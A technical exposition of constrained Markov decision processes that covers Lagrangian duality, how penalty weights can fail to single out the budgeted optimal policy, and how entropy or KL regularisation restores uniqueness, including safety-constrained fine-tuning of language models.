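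The frontier of a polygon consists of finitely many straight pieces, each with a finite slope. A finite weight therefore supports the frontier at every feasible budget, including the smallest. For the delivery robot, the smallest feasible budget is 1, and the slow route is the only optimal policy for every weight above 2. Algebraically, the result follows from linear-programming duality. If a linear program has an optimal solution, so does its dual, with the same value, and λ* is the optimal value of the dual variable for the budget constraint. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives a recent version of this argument.

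This argument does not require Slater's condition, which is that some policy costs strictly less than the budget. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) states that linear programming duality "does not depend on the Slater condition". Papers often assume the condition anyway. For example, *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses it to derive the zero gap for a program of the same form.

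The result extends to some problems in which the agent maximises its undiscounted long-run average reward per step. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, study finite problems in which the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does. In these problems, the occupancy measures of stationary policies form a polytope that can lack some of its boundary points, so the set may not be convex. The set still contains every corner of the polytope, and at any weight at least one of them solves the penalty problem. It also contains every interior point, and these come arbitrarily close to the best point within the budget if that point is missing. Yu and colleagues conclude that a finite λ* closes the gap whenever the budget is feasible, again without Slater's condition.

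The missing points still matter for policies, as an example with two rooms shows. An agent starts in room A, where each step spent staying earns 1 and costs 1. Staying in room B earns and costs nothing, and moving between the rooms costs 1 and earns nothing. Under a budget of 0.5 per step, the best conceivable average reward is 0.5, from spending half the time in each room without ever moving. A stationary policy that keeps using both rooms has to keep moving between them, so it can approach 0.5 by moving ever more rarely but cannot reach it. A weight of 1 closes the duality gap, but there is no best stationary policy for it to reproduce. A coin mixture that stays in A forever with probability one half, and otherwise moves to B for good, does earn 0.5 because a single move has no effect on a long-run average. The rule that stationary policies can match coin mixtures therefore holds for discounted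 problems but not for averages in general.

### Continuous problems and Slater's condition

Robots often have continuous states and actions, such as positions and motor torques. An occupancy measure then has infinitely many entries, the achievable set need not be a polygon, and duality for finite linear programs no longer applies. The zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues covers this case when states and actions lie in closed and bounded sets of real vectors. It assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that Slater's condition holds.

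The proof studies how the best achievable reward changes with the cost limits. Paternain and colleagues call this relationship the perturbation function, and with one cost it is the frontier F, with the limit measured from the budget d. Because rewards are bounded, they can exchange the infinite sum over time with the integral over trajectories, which makes reward and cost linear in the occupancy measure. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so for any two policies there is a third whose measure is the average of theirs, and the frontier is concave by the same argument as in the finite case. By a general theorem, which they call Fenchel–Moreau, a concave perturbation function and Slater's condition together imply a zero duality gap.

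On the chart, Slater's condition means that d is above the smallest feasible budget. A concave frontier has a supporting line of finite slope at every such budget, though it may lack one at the smallest. The frontier is concave because policies can randomise.

In one step of the proof, Paternain and colleagues claim that the occupancy measures form a convex and compact set, citing a theorem that Borkar (1988), in *A Convex Analytic Approach to Markov Decision Processes*, proved for countably many states. Their own states form a continuum, so the citation does not quite fit. This has little effect on the zero gap, because coin mixtures make the set convex whatever the states are. Compactness instead helps to guarantee that a best policy within budget exists, and without one there is nothing for a weight to reproduce. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*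 (2018) supplies existence results of this kind, with stationary randomised policies, for a broad class of state spaces that includes continuous ones.

Coin mixtures of a few deterministic policies are also sufficient in continuous problems. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) considers processes that eventually stop and whose long runs are uniformly unlikely under all policies. Discounted problems fit this description if one treats 1 − γ as the chance of stopping at each step. The paper proves that a mixture of n + 1 deterministic stationary policies can match any policy on n expected totals at once. With one reward and one cost, three policies are therefore enough to reach any point of the achievable set.

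### How large the weight has to be

Slater's condition also limits the size of the multiplier. Let π̃ be a policy that costs strictly less than d. The gap is zero, so F(d) equals g(λ*), and the score of π̃ at λ* cannot be higher:

F(d) ≥ J_R(π̃) + λ*(d − J_C(π̃)).

Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (F(d) − J_R(π̃)) / (d − J_C(π̃)).

Ding and colleagues prove this bound for every minimising weight. On the chart, the right-hand side of the bound is the slope of the line from the point of π̃ up to the frontier at d. For the delivery robot with a budget of 2, the slow route gives (6 − 4)/(2 − 1) = 2, which equals λ*.

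A designer who does not know F(d) can replace it with an upper limit. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, no policy earns more than 1/(1 − γ) in total, so λ* is at most 1/(1 − γ) divided by the slack d − J_C(π̃). With γ = 0.99 and a slack of 0.5, the limit on λ* is 200. Every weight above this limit gives a policy whose cost is below the budget, so the limit is a safe place to start a search. It may be far higher than necessary, because it does not depend on how much reward the task offers. Ding and colleagues cap λ at twice this limit while their algorithm adjusts it during training.

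### The tightest budget

As the slack shrinks, the bound grows without limit, and in continuous problems the multiplier may do the same. The frontier F(d) = √d, on which no finite weight gives a cost of zero, is an example. It arises if the agent makes a single decision, picking a number a between 0 and 1, say the speed of a robot, for a reward of √a and a cost of a. Randomising doesn't help, because the square root is already concave. The weight that returns a cost of d is the slope of the frontier,

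λ* = 1/(2√d).

The required weight is 5 for a budget of 0.01 and 50 for a budget of 0.0001. With a = 0 as the strictly feasible policy, the bound of Ding and colleagues is 1/√d, twice the required weight.

Slater's condition fails at d = 0, where only a = 0 is within budget and F(0) = 0. At any weight λ of at least 1/2, the best penalised score is 1/(4λ). The designer can bring this upper bound arbitrarily close to 0 by raising λ, so the duality gap is zero even though no finite weight stops the robot completely. At a weight of 50, the robot's cost is only 0.0001, which may be tolerable. If a budget of zero means the action is forbidden, the designer should remove it from the available actions instead of penalising it.

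Making the speeds discrete restores the guarantee for finite problems, but the weight depends on the spacing between speeds. If the robot can choose only among speeds 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, the slowest non-zero speed gives the most reward per unit of cost, 0.1/0.01 = 10, and any weight above 10 keeps the robot still. With steps of 0.0001, the threshold rises to 100.

### What a zero gap settles

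Paternain and colleagues sum up their theorem by saying that weights and budgets "trace the same Pareto front". This is correct for budgets above the smallest if one counts every maximiser at every weight. A designer who solves the penalty problem once per weight and keeps only the policy that comes back can miss part of the front. For the delivery robot, budgets from 1 to 4 trace a line, and this designer would get only its two ends, except at a weight of exactly 2.

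The stronger reading still appears in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) write that maximising with the weight fixed at λ* is "equivalent to solving the original constrained problem", and refer to a saddle point. A saddle point is a policy and a weight such that the policy maximises the penalised score at that weight and no other weight gives that policy a lower score. The budgeted optimum and λ* form such a pair, but a solver that receives λ* ensures only the first condition. The delivery robot's fast route is a maximiser at a weight of 2, but it exceeds the budget, so any higher weight would lower its score and the second condition fails.

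A zero gap means that the two values are equal. If λ* and a best budgeted policy both exist, it also implies weak reproduction. Whether reproduction is exact depends on which other policies tie at λ*.

The theorem also gives no formula for the weight, and Paternain and colleagues call the relationship between budgets and weights "not trivial". The theorem applies to the full class of randomised policies. For policies that a neural network represents, they prove only that the gap is small if the network can closely approximate every policy in that class.

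## Why the right weight can still return the wrong policy

In finite problems, the optimal policy within the budget is rarely the only one that maximises the penalised score at λ*. Policies that exceed the budget and policies that leave much of it unused often reach the same score, so a solver may return any of them.

### The delivery robot at every weight

Under its budget of 2, the delivery robot does best by taking the fast route with probability 1/3, which earns 6. If it takes that route with probability p, its penalised score is

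(4 + 6p) − λ(1 + 3p) = (4 − λ) + 3(2 − λ)p,

which is a straight line in p for any fixed λ. A sloping line has its maximum at one end of the range, and a flat line has it everywhere. No weight therefore makes p = 1/3 the only maximiser.

| Weight | Score of slow route | Score of p = 1/3 | Score of fast route | Policy returned | Its cost | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | fast | 4 | 10 |
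| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | any p | 1 to 4 | 4 to 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 | slow | 1 | 4 |

At a weight of 2, the result depends on details of the solver unrelated to the budget, such as the order in which it lists the actions. If it picks the fast route, the robot has twice as many near misses as the designer wanted. If it picks the slow route, the robot earns a third less reward than it could have.

Weights close to 2 cause nearly the same problem. At a weight of 1.999, the fast route scores 2.004, the budgeted optimum 2.002 and the slow route 2.001. An algorithm that estimates these scores from noisy samples cannot reliably rank them.

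### Corners and edges of the frontier

The robot's difficulty is typical of finite problems, whose achievable set is a polygon with deterministic policies at its corners. If the budget lies strictly between the costs of two neighbouring corners of the frontier, the budgeted optimum is inside the edge that joins them. The line of slope λ can last touch the polygon there only by running along the whole edge, so both corners tie with the optimum. The weight therefore reproduces the optimum only weakly, because one of these corners exceeds the budget and the other earns less than F(d).

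If the budget equals the cost of a corner, a range of weights returns that corner alone, and the reproduction is exact. The frontier has at most as many corners as there are deterministic policies, which is 1,024 for ten states with two actions each. A budget is binding if every optimal policy uses it up, and only finitely many binding budgets have a weight that reproduces the optimal policy exactly. For the delivery robot, these budgets are 1 and 4. A designer who takes the budget from a safety rule has no reason to expect it to equal the cost of a corner.

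Straight stretches of the frontier cause these ties, so problems with continuous actions may not have them. For the robot that earns √a at a cost of a, every budget above 0 and up to 1 has a weight that reproduces the optimal policy exactly, because the square root curves everywhere.

### Budgets with room to spare

A budget is slack if some policy earns the highest possible reward without using all of it. The multiplier is then zero, since a larger budget would not increase the reward. But a weight of zero ignores cost, so a policy that exceeds the budget can tie with one that meets it. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 5 and a third route, across the market square, which earns 10 like the fast route but costs 7. At a weight of zero the two routes tie, even though the market route exceeds the budget.

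A small positive weight breaks this tie in favor of the fast route. At 0.01, the fast route scores 9.96 and the market route 9.93. Every weight between 0 and 2 returns the fast route alone, so the multiplier is not among the weights that reproduce this optimum exactly. The same remedy works for every slack budget in a finite problem, because a small enough positive weight selects the lowest-cost policy among those with the highest reward, and that policy is within budget. With continuous actions, a positive weight may also reduce the reward slightly.

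### How much randomness the optimum needs

A budget between two corners requires a random policy, but very little randomness is enough. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, proved this for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward under one limit on its long-run average cost. They assume finitely many states. The set of actions may be continuous if it is compact, and rewards, costs and transition probabilities must vary continuously with the action. There must be one state that is reachable from all the others under every deterministic policy. Every deterministic policy that maximises reward alone must exceed the cost limit, and at least one deterministic policy must cost less than the limit.

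Under these conditions, some optimal policy tosses a biased coin at every step to choose between two deterministic policies. No policy does better, even if it uses the whole history. The proof finds the two policies by approaching the critical weight from both sides:

1. As the weight rises, the cost of the maximisers falls. At some weight λ* it passes from above the limit to the limit or below.
2. Maximisers at weights just below λ* lead to a deterministic policy that costs at least the limit, and those just above λ* lead to one that costs at most the limit. Both are maximisers at λ* itself.
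3. Tossing a coin between them at every step gives another maximiser, whatever the coin's bias.
4. The long-run cost changes continuously with the bias, so some bias makes it equal to the limit. A maximiser that costs exactly the limit is optimal, as in Everett's theorem.

Beutler and Ross warn that the long-run cost is not simply the weighted average of the two policies' costs, so the designer has to solve for the coin's bias. Step 3 also needs more than equal scores, because a policy can reach the best average while choosing badly in states it eventually stops visiting, and a coin toss might send the agent back to them. Both policies must choose well in every state, as those found in step 2 do. If the limit equals the lowest achievable cost, λ* may be infinite, and Beutler and Ross had no method for that case. The same difficulty arises for the square-root frontier at a budget of zero.

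In a note added in proof, they report the stronger result that some optimal policy randomises between two actions in at most one state and is deterministic everywhere else. Ross extended this to several budgets in *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989). With finitely many states and actions and K limits on long-run average costs, some optimal policy randomises in at most K states. The theorem requires the unichain condition, which means that every deterministic policy eventually confines the agent to a single group of states that it keeps revisiting.

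For discounted problems, the limit of K extra actions follows from the linear program. A corner solution of a linear program has no more positive unknowns than constraints. If the agent visits n states, the constraints are n flow equations and K budgets, so at most n + K state–action pairs have a positive share of its time. Each visited state needs at least one such pair, which leaves at most K extra. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a bound of this kind for countably many states and compact action sets, and Borkar (1990), in *Controlled Markov chains with constraints*, proves one for long-run averages over countably many states, if the costs penalise instability.

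These results also show that the tie occurs in the one state where the optimal policy randomises. There, λ* makes two actions equally good, and the budget, not the weight, determines the probability of choosing each. For example, at the yard robot's multiplier of 2.5, moving a crate is worth 1 − 2.5 × 0.4 = 0, the same as driving to the dock. The robot must keep working with probability 10/11 under a budget of 2 and 10/13 under a budget of 1, but the weight is the same for both.

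When cost and reward are long-run averages, a policy can use memory instead of randomizing. Ross shows that, for one budget, a round-robin policy, which switches between policies in a fixed pattern, is also optimal. A robot that makes deliveries every day could take the fast route on every third delivery, for an average cost of 2 and an average reward of 6. A fixed weight doesn't single out this pattern either, because all the patterns tie at a weight of 2.

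### An optimum that depends on where the agent starts

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example in which the weight stays the same while the optimal policy changes completely. An agent starts in the left state with probability β and in the right state otherwise. On the left it can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1. On the right it can only stay, which also earns 1. A second reward is the same except that moving right earns −1, and its expected total must be at least 0. Equivalently, moving right has a cost of 1, each step on the right has a cost of −1, and the expected total cost must be at most 0.

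Szepesvári sets the discount factor to zero, so only the first step counts. If p is the probability of staying on the left, the expected reward is

β(1 − p) + (1 − β) = 1 − βp,

and the constraint is

−β(1 − p) + (1 − β) ≥ 0, or p ≥ (2β − 1)/β.

Reward falls as p rises, so the best policy uses the smallest p that the cost constraint allows. For β above one half, this is p* = (2β − 1)/β, at which the agent moves right from the left-hand state exactly as often as it starts on the right and receives a negative cost. If it starts on the left 60% of the time, it should stay there with probability 1/3. This probability rises to 2/3 if it starts on the left 75% of the time, and to 1 if it always starts there.

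At a weight of λ, moving right is worth 1 − λ and staying on the left is worth 0. The multiplier is therefore 1 for every β strictly between one half and 1. At that weight every p scores 2 − 2β, so knowing the correct weight gives the designer no information about p*.

The example also shows that a constrained problem may have no policy that is best from every starting state. An ordinary MDP always has one, so its solution remains optimal if the mix of starting states changes. In the constrained problem, a policy computed for one mix can break the budget under another. For example, a policy with p = 1/3 uses up the budget when β is 0.6 but breaks it when β is 0.75, where its expected second reward is −0.25.

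The same problem occurs with a less extreme discount factor. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) work the same example with γ = 1/4 and β = 7/9, and find that the only optimal stationary policy stays on the left with probability 1/2. The multiplier becomes 2, and all choices tie again. Their formulas imply that the conflict disappears when γ is at least 1/2, because the later refunds on the right offset the initial cost of moving.

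### The tie as the equilibrium of a game

Szepesvári explains such ties with rock-paper-scissors, in which the loser pays the winner one unit. In equilibrium, both players choose each move with probability 1/3. If Bob does this, Alice breaks even on average whatever she plays, so always playing rock is as good a reply as any. But Bob could then win every time by switching to paper, and Alice can rule out any such gain only by also playing each move with probability 1/3.

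A saddle point of the budget problem is an equilibrium of the same kind, with an opponent who chooses λ to minimize the policy's score, J_R − λ(J_C − d). For the delivery robot, every policy has a score of 6 at λ = 2. The opponent can lower the fast route's score to 4 by raising λ to 3, and the slow route's score to 4 by reducing λ to 0. At p = 1/3, the cost equals the budget, so the score is 6 at every λ.

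The budgeted optimum therefore differs from the other tied policies in how its score changes with the weight. When the weight is fixed in advance, the opponent never responds, so the robot scores just as well with any of the tied policies. An entropy bonus can break the tie by rewarding randomness directly. Some algorithms restore the opponent by letting the weight change, although their policies may then oscillate.

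### Other reward functions

No reward function, whether or not it has the form r − λc, can make a mix of the two routes the delivery robot's only optimal policy. Any reward function gives each route a single value. If the values differ, the robot should always take the route with the higher one. If they are equal, every p is optimal.

The argument extends to any MDP. If a policy is optimal for some reward function and randomises between actions a and b in a state it visits, the two actions must be equally good there. Otherwise, the agent could improve by choosing the better one more often. A policy that always takes a in that state is therefore also optimal, so no stationary reward function can make a randomising policy the only optimum. If every optimal policy under the budget must randomise, then optimising a stationary reward can't be guaranteed to return one of them.

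In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove a related result for a wider class of problems, in which the agent minimises a convex function of its occupancy measure. They list constrained MDPs as part of this class. For some problems in the class, no stationary reward has exactly the same set of optimal policies. Their example is an agent that should spread its visits across states as evenly as possible, which may be impossible with a deterministic policy. The reward in the paper's title is a sequence of rewards that changes during training, and the solution is an average of the resulting policies.

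Letting the reward depend on the past does not help either. A randomised policy is equivalent to picking at random among deterministic policies, which may use the history. Its expected score is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well.

By contrast, a reward of +1 for following a given deterministic stationary policy and −1 for any other action makes that policy optimal, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out. Such a reward can even single out a policy whose point lies below the line between two others, which no penalty weight can do. But the designer has to know the policy before writing the reward, so the construction doesn't help find a budgeted optimum.

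### What this means for the reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Szepesvári notes that constrained MDPs go directly against a narrow reading of the hypothesis, on which one reward function is enough for any problem. He reads it as advice to concentrate on problems with one objective because the field will progress fastest that way, and the counterexample does not refute that advice.

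*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) states exactly what the hypothesis requires. It treats a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories. If the preference satisfies the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, some reward that depends on the history expresses it. If it also satisfies a fifth axiom, about how delay affects preferences, the reward need only depend on the latest step.

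Hamidi and Deacon (2025) point out in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, citing Bowling and colleagues, that a budget on expected cost can violate two of the standard axioms. Under one of these, Independence, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C with the same odds. Suppose that the delivery robot may also stay at its depot, with a reward and a cost of zero. Under a budget of 2, the designer prefers the slow route because the fast route costs 4. But if a fair coin flip determines whether the robot goes out, the fast route has an expected cost of 2, which is within the budget, and an expected reward of 5, while the slow route has an expected reward of only 2. The designer now prefers the fast route, although the coin flip affected both options equally.

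The other is Continuity, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be the slow route, B the depot and C the fast route, which exceeds the budget and therefore ranks last. A lottery that picks the slow route with probability of at least 2/3 is within budget and earns between 4 and 6, so it is better than the depot. With any lower probability, the lottery exceeds the budget and is worse than the depot. No lottery is exactly as good as the depot, because the designer's preference changes abruptly at the budget limit.

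A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the budget is at fault. Bowling and colleagues defend Independence by arguing that anyone who prefers an apple to a banana should still prefer it when a coin toss may yield chocolate instead. By the same reasoning, a pedestrian on the fast route is in no less danger because the robot might have stayed at home. If what matters is harm to pedestrians, every near miss should count equally, and a penalty weight expresses that goal correctly. This is a good argument for choosing a penalty over a budget, but it does not help someone who has to comply with a budget.

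An operator with an allowance of 200 near misses for a whole fleet may care about the actual total. Suppose it prefers high reward but counts a heavy loss whenever the total exceeds 200. This preference satisfies the four axioms, so a reward that depends on the running total can express it. But such a reward limits the realised cost, and the best policy may differ from the one under a limit on expected cost.

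Hamidi and Deacon think biological goals are naturally expressed as budgets, because variables such as temperature and acidity have lethal limits. An animal that must gather food while keeping its risk within a survival budget might do best by foraging half the time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues from the axioms only for openness to other ways of describing an agent's goals.

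Whether the right weight is enough also depends on what it means for a reward to express a goal. On a weak reading, the reward only has to make the desired policy optimal. The delivery robot's reward does this for the budgeted optimum at a weight of 2, but it makes every other policy optimal too. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward to rank all policies in the right order, since training seldom finds the true optimum and so it matters how the reward ranks imperfect policies. They prove that a reward can reproduce a ranking based on several objectives only if a weighted sum of those objectives does. One ranking they study orders policies that miss a threshold by how close they come, and policies that meet it by their performance on a second objective. No reward reproduces this ranking except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy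 meets the threshold. For the delivery robot, a policy's place in the ranking rises as p increases to 1/3 and drops sharply just beyond it, whereas the penalised score is always a straight line in p.

### Several budgets

With several budgets, the penalty problem has a separate weight for each, and even more policies can tie. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give a small example, the monitoring problem, in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. In the long run it must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and it should spend as much of the remaining time as possible at the base.

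The two minimums take up at least two thirds of the time, so the best possible split is a third in each place. The agent achieves it by choosing between its two available actions with equal probability at every step. In the penalty problem, a step at the base is worth 1, and steps in the two regions are worth λ₁ and λ₂. No pair of weights other than (1, 1) has the even split among its maximisers:

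- If both weights are below 1, the agent maximises its time at the base. It can't stay there for two steps running, so it spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the regions.
- If the larger weight is above 1, the agent spends no time at the base in the long run.
- If one weight is 1 and the other is below 1, the agent spends no time in the region with the lower weight.

When the multipliers are (1, 1), every step is worth the same wherever the agent is, so every policy maximises the penalty objective. The penalty problem therefore doesn't rule out any policy, even though the duality gap is zero and the multipliers are correct.

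This problem also shows why Ross's theorem needs its unichain condition. The condition fails here because a deterministic policy can keep the agent forever in whichever region it is in. For an agent that starts at the base, any stationary policy that achieves the even split has to randomise at the base and in both regions, even though there are only two budgets. If the agent goes from the base to the first region with probability a, it must leave that region with probability a at each step and the second region with probability 1 − a. Here a must be strictly between 0 and 1, because otherwise the agent would never reach one of the regions.

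Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that weak reproduction also holds with several budgets, meaning that every budgeted optimum is among the maximisers at λ*. The reproduction is exact if there is only one maximiser; otherwise, the designer still has to find the right policy among them. The researchers expect such ties to be common because constrained problems often have only randomised solutions. Their remedy is to include the weights in the state that the agent observes and to keep adjusting them while it acts.

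Designers sometimes add up different kinds of harm and put one weight on the total. This can fail even when there are no ties. Suppose a robot may have at most 2 near misses and 2 scratched parcels per day. One route earns 10 with 4 near misses and no scratches, and another earns 8 with 2 of each. Only the second is within both limits. But both have a total harm of 4, so at any single weight μ the scores are 10 − 4μ and 8 − 4μ, and the first route always scores higher. Separate weights solve the problem. With a weight of 1.5 on near misses and none on scratches, the first route scores 4 and the second scores 5.

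## When entropy or KL regularisation makes one weight enough

Several policies can tie at λ* because the penalised score is linear in the occupancy measure, so it can stay constant along an edge of the achievable set. If the score is strictly concave, two policies with different occupancy measures cannot both maximise it, so one weight is enough to single out the budgeted optimum. Designers often add a term with this effect for other reasons, such as to keep an agent exploring or a language model close to its starting point.

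### Why curvature removes the tie

If the penalised objective is strictly concave in the occupancy measure, it has only one maximiser. Strict concavity means that the objective's value midway between any two different measures is higher than the average of its values at those measures. If two different measures both maximised the objective, their average, which is also the occupancy measure of some policy, would score higher than either of them, which is impossible.

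If the duality gap is zero and λ* is finite, the budgeted optimum is a maximiser at λ*, so it must be the only one. Weak reproduction then becomes exact for every binding budget with a finite multiplier, and also for slack budgets, because the single maximiser at a weight of zero already meets the budget.

An entropy bonus supplies the curvature. The entropy of a policy in a state is −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s), which is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if it takes all actions equally often. The regularised penalty problem is to maximise

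J_R(π) − λJ_C(π) + τH(π),

where H(π) is the expected discounted sum of these entropies and τ > 0, the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. In terms of the occupancy measure,

(1 − γ) H(π) = −Σ ν(s, a) ln( ν(s, a) / ν(s) ).

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) uses the log-sum inequality to show that this expression is concave. The inequality is strict unless the two occupancy measures have the same ratio ν(s, a)/ν(s), which means that their policies act alike in every state that both visit. Two such policies start in the same states and reach the same next states with the same probabilities at every step, so their occupancy measures are identical. For two different measures, the inequality is therefore strict in at least one state, so H is strictly concave. Adding the reward and cost terms preserves strict concavity because they are linear.

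A penalty for departing from a reference policy π_ref works the same way. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π/π_ref) under π, which differs from negative entropy only by a term linear in ν. An entropy bonus is, up to a constant, a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy.

Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2021), in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization*, measure how much curvature the entropy adds. They assume that every policy spends at least some minimum share of its time in every state. Any other policy then scores below the maximiser by at least a constant times τ times the squared distance between their action probabilities. The maximiser's expected cost therefore changes continuously with the weight, so bisection converges to the delivery robot's budget instead of jumping past it as it does without entropy.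 Ying and colleagues show that with one constraint the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

### The two routes with an entropy bonus

If the delivery robot takes the fast route with probability p, its regularised score is

(4 + 6p) − λ(1 + 3p) − τ[ p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) ].

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

6 − 3λ = τ ln( p / (1 − p) ),

so p is the logistic function of (6 − 3λ)/τ:

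p = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(6 − 3λ)/τ ) ).

The budget of 2 requires p = 1/3, so ln(p/(1 − p)) = −ln 2. Solving for the weight gives λ = 2 + (τ ln 2)/3, or about 2 + 0.231τ. At a temperature of 1, a weight of 2.231 makes p = 1/3 the only maximiser.

The designer has to recompute the weight after adding the entropy bonus. At the old multiplier of 2, the two routes have equal penalised rewards, so the bonus makes the robot take each route half the time. Its expected cost is then 2.5, which exceeds the budget however small τ is.

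At a low temperature, a small error in the weight can also change the robot's expected cost a lot. The expected cost falls as λ rises, at a rate of 9p(1 − p)/τ, which is 2/τ at the budgeted optimum. The table shows the effect of a 0.01 error in the weight.

| Temperature τ | Correct weight | p if the weight is 0.01 too high | Cost | p if the weight is 0.01 too low | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
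| 1 | 2.2310 | 0.33 | 1.98 | 0.34 | 2.02 |
| 0.1 | 2.0231 | 0.27 | 1.81 | 0.40 | 2.21 |
| 0.01 | 2.0023 | 0.02 | 1.07 | 0.91 | 3.73 |

At a temperature of 0.01, an error of half a per cent in the weight causes most of the jump between routes that the unregularised robot makes. To keep the cost within 0.1 of the budget, the designer would need to know the weight to within about 0.0005. At every positive temperature, some weight reproduces the constrained optimal policy exactly, but at low temperatures this is of little use to someone who estimates the weight from noisy data.

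For general CMDPs, Ying and colleagues bound how much the expected totals can change per unit change in the weights, and their bound is also proportional to 1/τ. It grows roughly as 1/(1 − γ)³, so raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about a thousand. The bound is for the worst case, and a particular problem may be much less sensitive.

### The optimum of a slightly different problem

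A higher temperature makes the weight easier to find, but the resulting policy is optimal for the regularised problem, not the original one. This makes no difference for the robot with two routes, because the budget alone fixes p at 1/3, but it does when there are more options. Suppose the robot can also stay at its depot, for zero reward and zero cost. Without entropy, the best policy under a budget of 2 never stays there. At a temperature of 1, the optimal policy under the same budget stays at the depot 9% of the time, takes the slow route 55% of the time and takes the fast route 36% of the time. A weight of about 2.14 produces this policy, which earns 5.83 instead of 6.

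A short argument limits the loss. Let π_τ be the optimum of the regularised budget problem and π* the optimum of the original one. Both are within budget, so π_τ has at least as high a regularised reward:

J_R(π_τ) + τH(π_τ) ≥ J_R(π*) + τH(π*).

The loss J_R(π*) − J_R(π_τ) is therefore at most τ( H(π_τ) − H(π*) ), which is no more than τ ln|A| / (1 − γ) when each state has |A| actions. For the robot with three options, this last bound is 1.10, far more than the actual loss of 0.17.

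In their 2023 paper on last-iterate convergence, Ding and colleagues prove related bounds for a version that also adds τλ²/2 to the objective, which makes the best λ for a given policy unique too. The regularised solution is a saddle point of the original problem up to two errors, τH(π_τ) and τλ²/2. They show that with a temperature of order ε², their training algorithm's final policy comes within ε of the best reward and exceeds the budget by at most ε. In an experiment with τ = 0.08, this algorithm met the constraint and ended with slightly less reward than an unregularised one.

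### Fine-tuning a language model under a safety budget

Language models are the most prominent case in which the regularised problem is the one that designers want to solve. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model r(x, y) learns from their choices to score response y to prompt x. A second model, c(x, y), can learn to score harmfulness. The designer then fine-tunes the language model to maximise

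E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ d,

where π_ref is the model before fine-tuning and β > 0 sets the price of departing from it. Designers include the KL charge because the reward model is imperfect, and a model that drifts far from π_ref may exploit its errors or write worse text.

If one treats a whole response as a single action, the penalty problem has an exact solution. For one prompt and a weight λ, define

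π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( (r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β ) / Z_λ(x),

where Z_λ(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

r − λc = β ln( π_λ / π_ref ) + β ln Z_λ.

Substituting this into the penalised objective, E[r − λc] − β E[ln(π/π_ref)], leaves

β ln Z_λ(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_λ).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so π_λ is the unique maximiser. Fine-tuning at the weight λ amounts to multiplying each of the original model's probabilities by a factor that rises with reward and falls with cost.

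The formula also shows how cost responds to the weight. Differentiating π_λ with respect to λ gives

dπ_λ/dλ = −π_λ ( c − E[c] ) / β,

where the expectation is over the responses to that prompt. Multiplying by c and adding up over responses yields

dE[c]/dλ = −( E[c²] − E[c]² ) / β = −Var(c)/β.

Averaging over prompts gives the rate for the whole model. The delivery robot's rate of 9p(1 − p)/τ has the same form, because 9p(1 − p) is the variance of its route's cost.

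As long as some prompts have responses with different costs, the variance is positive and expected cost always falls as the weight rises. At weight zero, it equals the cost of the model fine-tuned for reward alone. As the weight grows, it approaches the cost of always giving the least harmful response that π_ref can produce. For every budget strictly between these two values, exactly one weight gives the optimal policy.

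With several budgets, each set of weights still has a unique maximiser, but different sets may have the same one. For example, if two safety scores are always equal, only the sum of their weights matters.

### Finding the weight before training

Constrained fine-tuning usually alternates between training the model and adjusting the weight, as *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes. The exact solution offers a shortcut. Its maximum gives the dual function as

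g(λ) = β E[ ln Z_λ(x) ] + λd,

and Z_λ(x) is just the average of exp( (r − λc)/β ) over responses from the original model. A designer can therefore sample responses from π_ref, score them once, and minimise g without any training.

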